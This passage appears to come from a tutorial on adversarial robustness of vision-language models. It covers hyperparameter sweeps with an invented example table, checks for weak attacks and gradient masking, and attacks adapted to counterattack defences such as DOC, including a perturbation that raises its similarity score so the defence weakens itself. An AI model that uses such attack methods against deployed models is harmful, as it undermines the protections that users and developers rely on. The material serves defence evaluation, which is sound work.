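1. Fine-tune a model in the ordinary way, on the same data, to serve as the baseline. Set the lowest acceptable clean accuracy relative to this model.
2. Set aside validation and test data. Keep all versions of an image in the same set, and fix the perturbations or the attack for every model.
3. Train models with several values of λ and several training budgets. Space the values of λ widely, for instance 0.1, 1 and 10.
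4. Measure clean and perturbed accuracy on the validation data, and plot each model as a point with one accuracy on each axis.
5. Discard every dominated setting, meaning one for which another setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one.
6. Discard settings below the clean limit, and choose the one with the highest perturbed accuracy from the rest.
7. Run the chosen model once on the test data.

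All models must be evaluated with the same perturbation budget, even if their training budgets differ. The choice of the weight λ also depends on the training budget. For small perturbations, the change in the output probabilities is roughly proportional to ε, so the KL divergence grows roughly with ε². Doubling the training budget therefore makes the penalty about four times as strong at the same λ, so a sweep should include smaller values of λ for larger budgets.

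The next table is an invented example. The evaluation attack has a budget of 4/255, and the developer accepts a drop in clean accuracy of at most two percentage points, so clean accuracy must be at least 88.0%.

| Invented setting | λ | Training budget | Clean | Attacked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary fine-tuning | none | 90.0 | 2.0 | baseline |
| B | 1 | 2/255 | 89.4 | 24.0 | keep |
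| C | 3 | 2/255 | 88.7 | 31.0 | keep |
| D | 10 | 2/255 | 86.9 | 33.0 | discard, dominated by F |
| E | 1 | 4/255 | 88.5 | 30.0 | discard, dominated by C |
| F | 3 | 4/255 | 88.1 | 36.0 | choose |
| G | 10 | 4/255 | 84.0 | 39.0 | discard, clean accuracy too low |

Setting F has the highest attacked accuracy among the acceptable models, but its clean accuracy is only 0.1 points above the limit. If the validation set has 2,000 items and F gets 3.4% of them newly wrong and 1.5% newly right compared with A, the loss of 1.9 points has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the true loss could easily exceed two points. The developer should train C and F again with different random seeds, and choose C if F's average clean accuracy falls below the limit.

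The final test is necessary because the best of several noisy results is partly due to luck. If the developer returns to the sweep after a disappointing test score, the test set becomes another validation set and can no longer give an unbiased result. Tang and colleagues chose their consistency weight and adversary radius with small sweeps on validation data. Jiang and colleagues compared DOC's settings by average score on the same 16 datasets they used for their main results, so the main results may be slightly optimistic.

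### Checking that the attack works

To rule out a weak attack, the developer should increase the number of search steps until accuracy stops falling, and repeat the search from several random starting points. An item counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly after every search. If each search on a vulnerable image has a 10% chance of success, one search misses the vulnerability 90% of the time, but 20 independent searches all miss it only 12% of the time.

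Accuracy should also fall as the evaluation budget grows. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, so no model can be more accurate than one that always gives the most common answer. If measured accuracy is higher than that, the search for adversarial perturbations is failing.

Uninformative gradients are a common reason for such failures. Rounding and JPEG compression have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based search through them has no direction to follow. The attacker can apply the operation in the forward pass but treat it as the identity function when computing the gradient. Very confident predictions cause a similar problem, because the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes tiny and may be rounded to zero. An attack can avoid this by maximising the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct class.

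For the same reason, the variant of PGD that Cai and colleagues use in training would be a poor test of a very confident model. Its steps shrink with the gradient, so it would barely change the input and could give a falsely high score.

A developer can detect bad gradients by trying attacks that don't use the defended model's gradients, such as random searches and images optimised against the original encoder. A full gradient attack on the defended model should lower accuracy at least as much as these do. If it doesn't, the gradient attack has a fault.

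The results for the original counterattack contain a warning of this kind. Averaged over five random seeds, its accuracy was slightly higher under AutoAttack (21.97%) than under ten-step PGD (21.43%), although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. One possible reason is that AutoAttack moves some images only just far enough to fool the undefended CLIP, so the counterattack can easily move them back.

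### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adapted attack includes the defence in its search. If *c*(*x*, *r*) is the counterattack on image *x*, with random numbers *r*, the attacker solves:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_r\Big[L\big(f(x+\delta+c(x+\delta,r)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

At each step, the attacker runs the counterattack several times with different random numbers and averages the gradients. DOC's counterattack uses the sign function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. A simple solution is to treat *c* as a constant while computing the gradient, then recompute it for the next step.

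DOC's adjustable strength gives the attacker another target. The weight of the counterattack is:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\gamma(\tau-s)\big)}$$

Here *s* is one minus the average cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the embeddings of noisy copies, and τ and γ are constants. The counterattack is strongest when *s* is low, which agrees with Xing and colleagues' finding that attacked images are unusually stable under small noise. Jiang and colleagues describe a low *s* as a sign of a clean image, but this contradicts their formula. An attacker could search for a perturbation that both causes a wrong answer and raises *s* above τ, so that DOC replaces most of its counterattack with random noise. Only an experiment can show whether an attacker can find such a perturbation within a budget of 4/255.

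Jiang and colleagues also tested a budget of 8/255 and present the results as evidence that diverse counterattacks help against adaptive attacks. But a larger budget only allows bigger pixel changes, and an attack is adaptive only if its search takes the defence into account.

### Constant answers and untested perturbations

A model can also appear robust because it always gives the same answer, as FARE may have done on PCAM in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, TeCoA trained at 4/255 scored 49.98% on clean PCAM images and 44.13% under attack, no better than always giving the same answer would. When PCAM is excluded, TeCoA's average accuracy under attack falls from 10.15% to 7.9% and PMG-AFT's falls from 10.95% to 9.3%, while FARE's stays at 3.8%. A developer should count how often the model gives each answer and compare its accuracy with the accuracy of always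 giving the most common answer.

The tests should also include perturbations that the training did not cover. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on adversarial perturbations of the text, the image or both, and tested the models on each kind. Training on text perturbations alone provided most of the robustness to reworded instructions, and adding image perturbations improved it only slightly. Robustness to image perturbations required adversarial training on images.

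That result comes from reinforcement learning, so it may not carry over exactly to supervised fine-tuning. But the same thing might happen there, because if both inputs in a consistency loss contain the same image, the loss never penalises the model for changing its answer when the image changes.

A model that handles new wordings well may still lose accuracy under other changes. PIRL's accuracy on VQA-RAD was 72.6% with the usual instruction and 73.4% with new templates, but it fell to 65.3% in a broader test that included irrelevant sentences, cropped images and added noise. In the same test, every model's accuracy on MathVista fell to between 20% and 25%, even for models with no extra training. The test had turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, which made them harder. Running the untreated model on each new perturbation helps to distinguish a harder task from a failure of robust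 training.

A list of perturbations can never be complete, but Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the gaps matter. For any one model, with accuracies written as fractions:

$$\big|A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{test}}\big| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{real}},P_{\text{test}})$$

TV is the total variation distance, the smallest share of one perturbation mixture that must change to match the other. Suppose 15% of real inputs are photographs of computer screens, which the test omits, and the rest match the test mixture. Real accuracy can then differ from test accuracy by at most 15 points. This limit is useful for faults and editing operations whose frequency a developer can estimate. It is of little use against an attacker, who can apply a perturbation missing from the test to every input.
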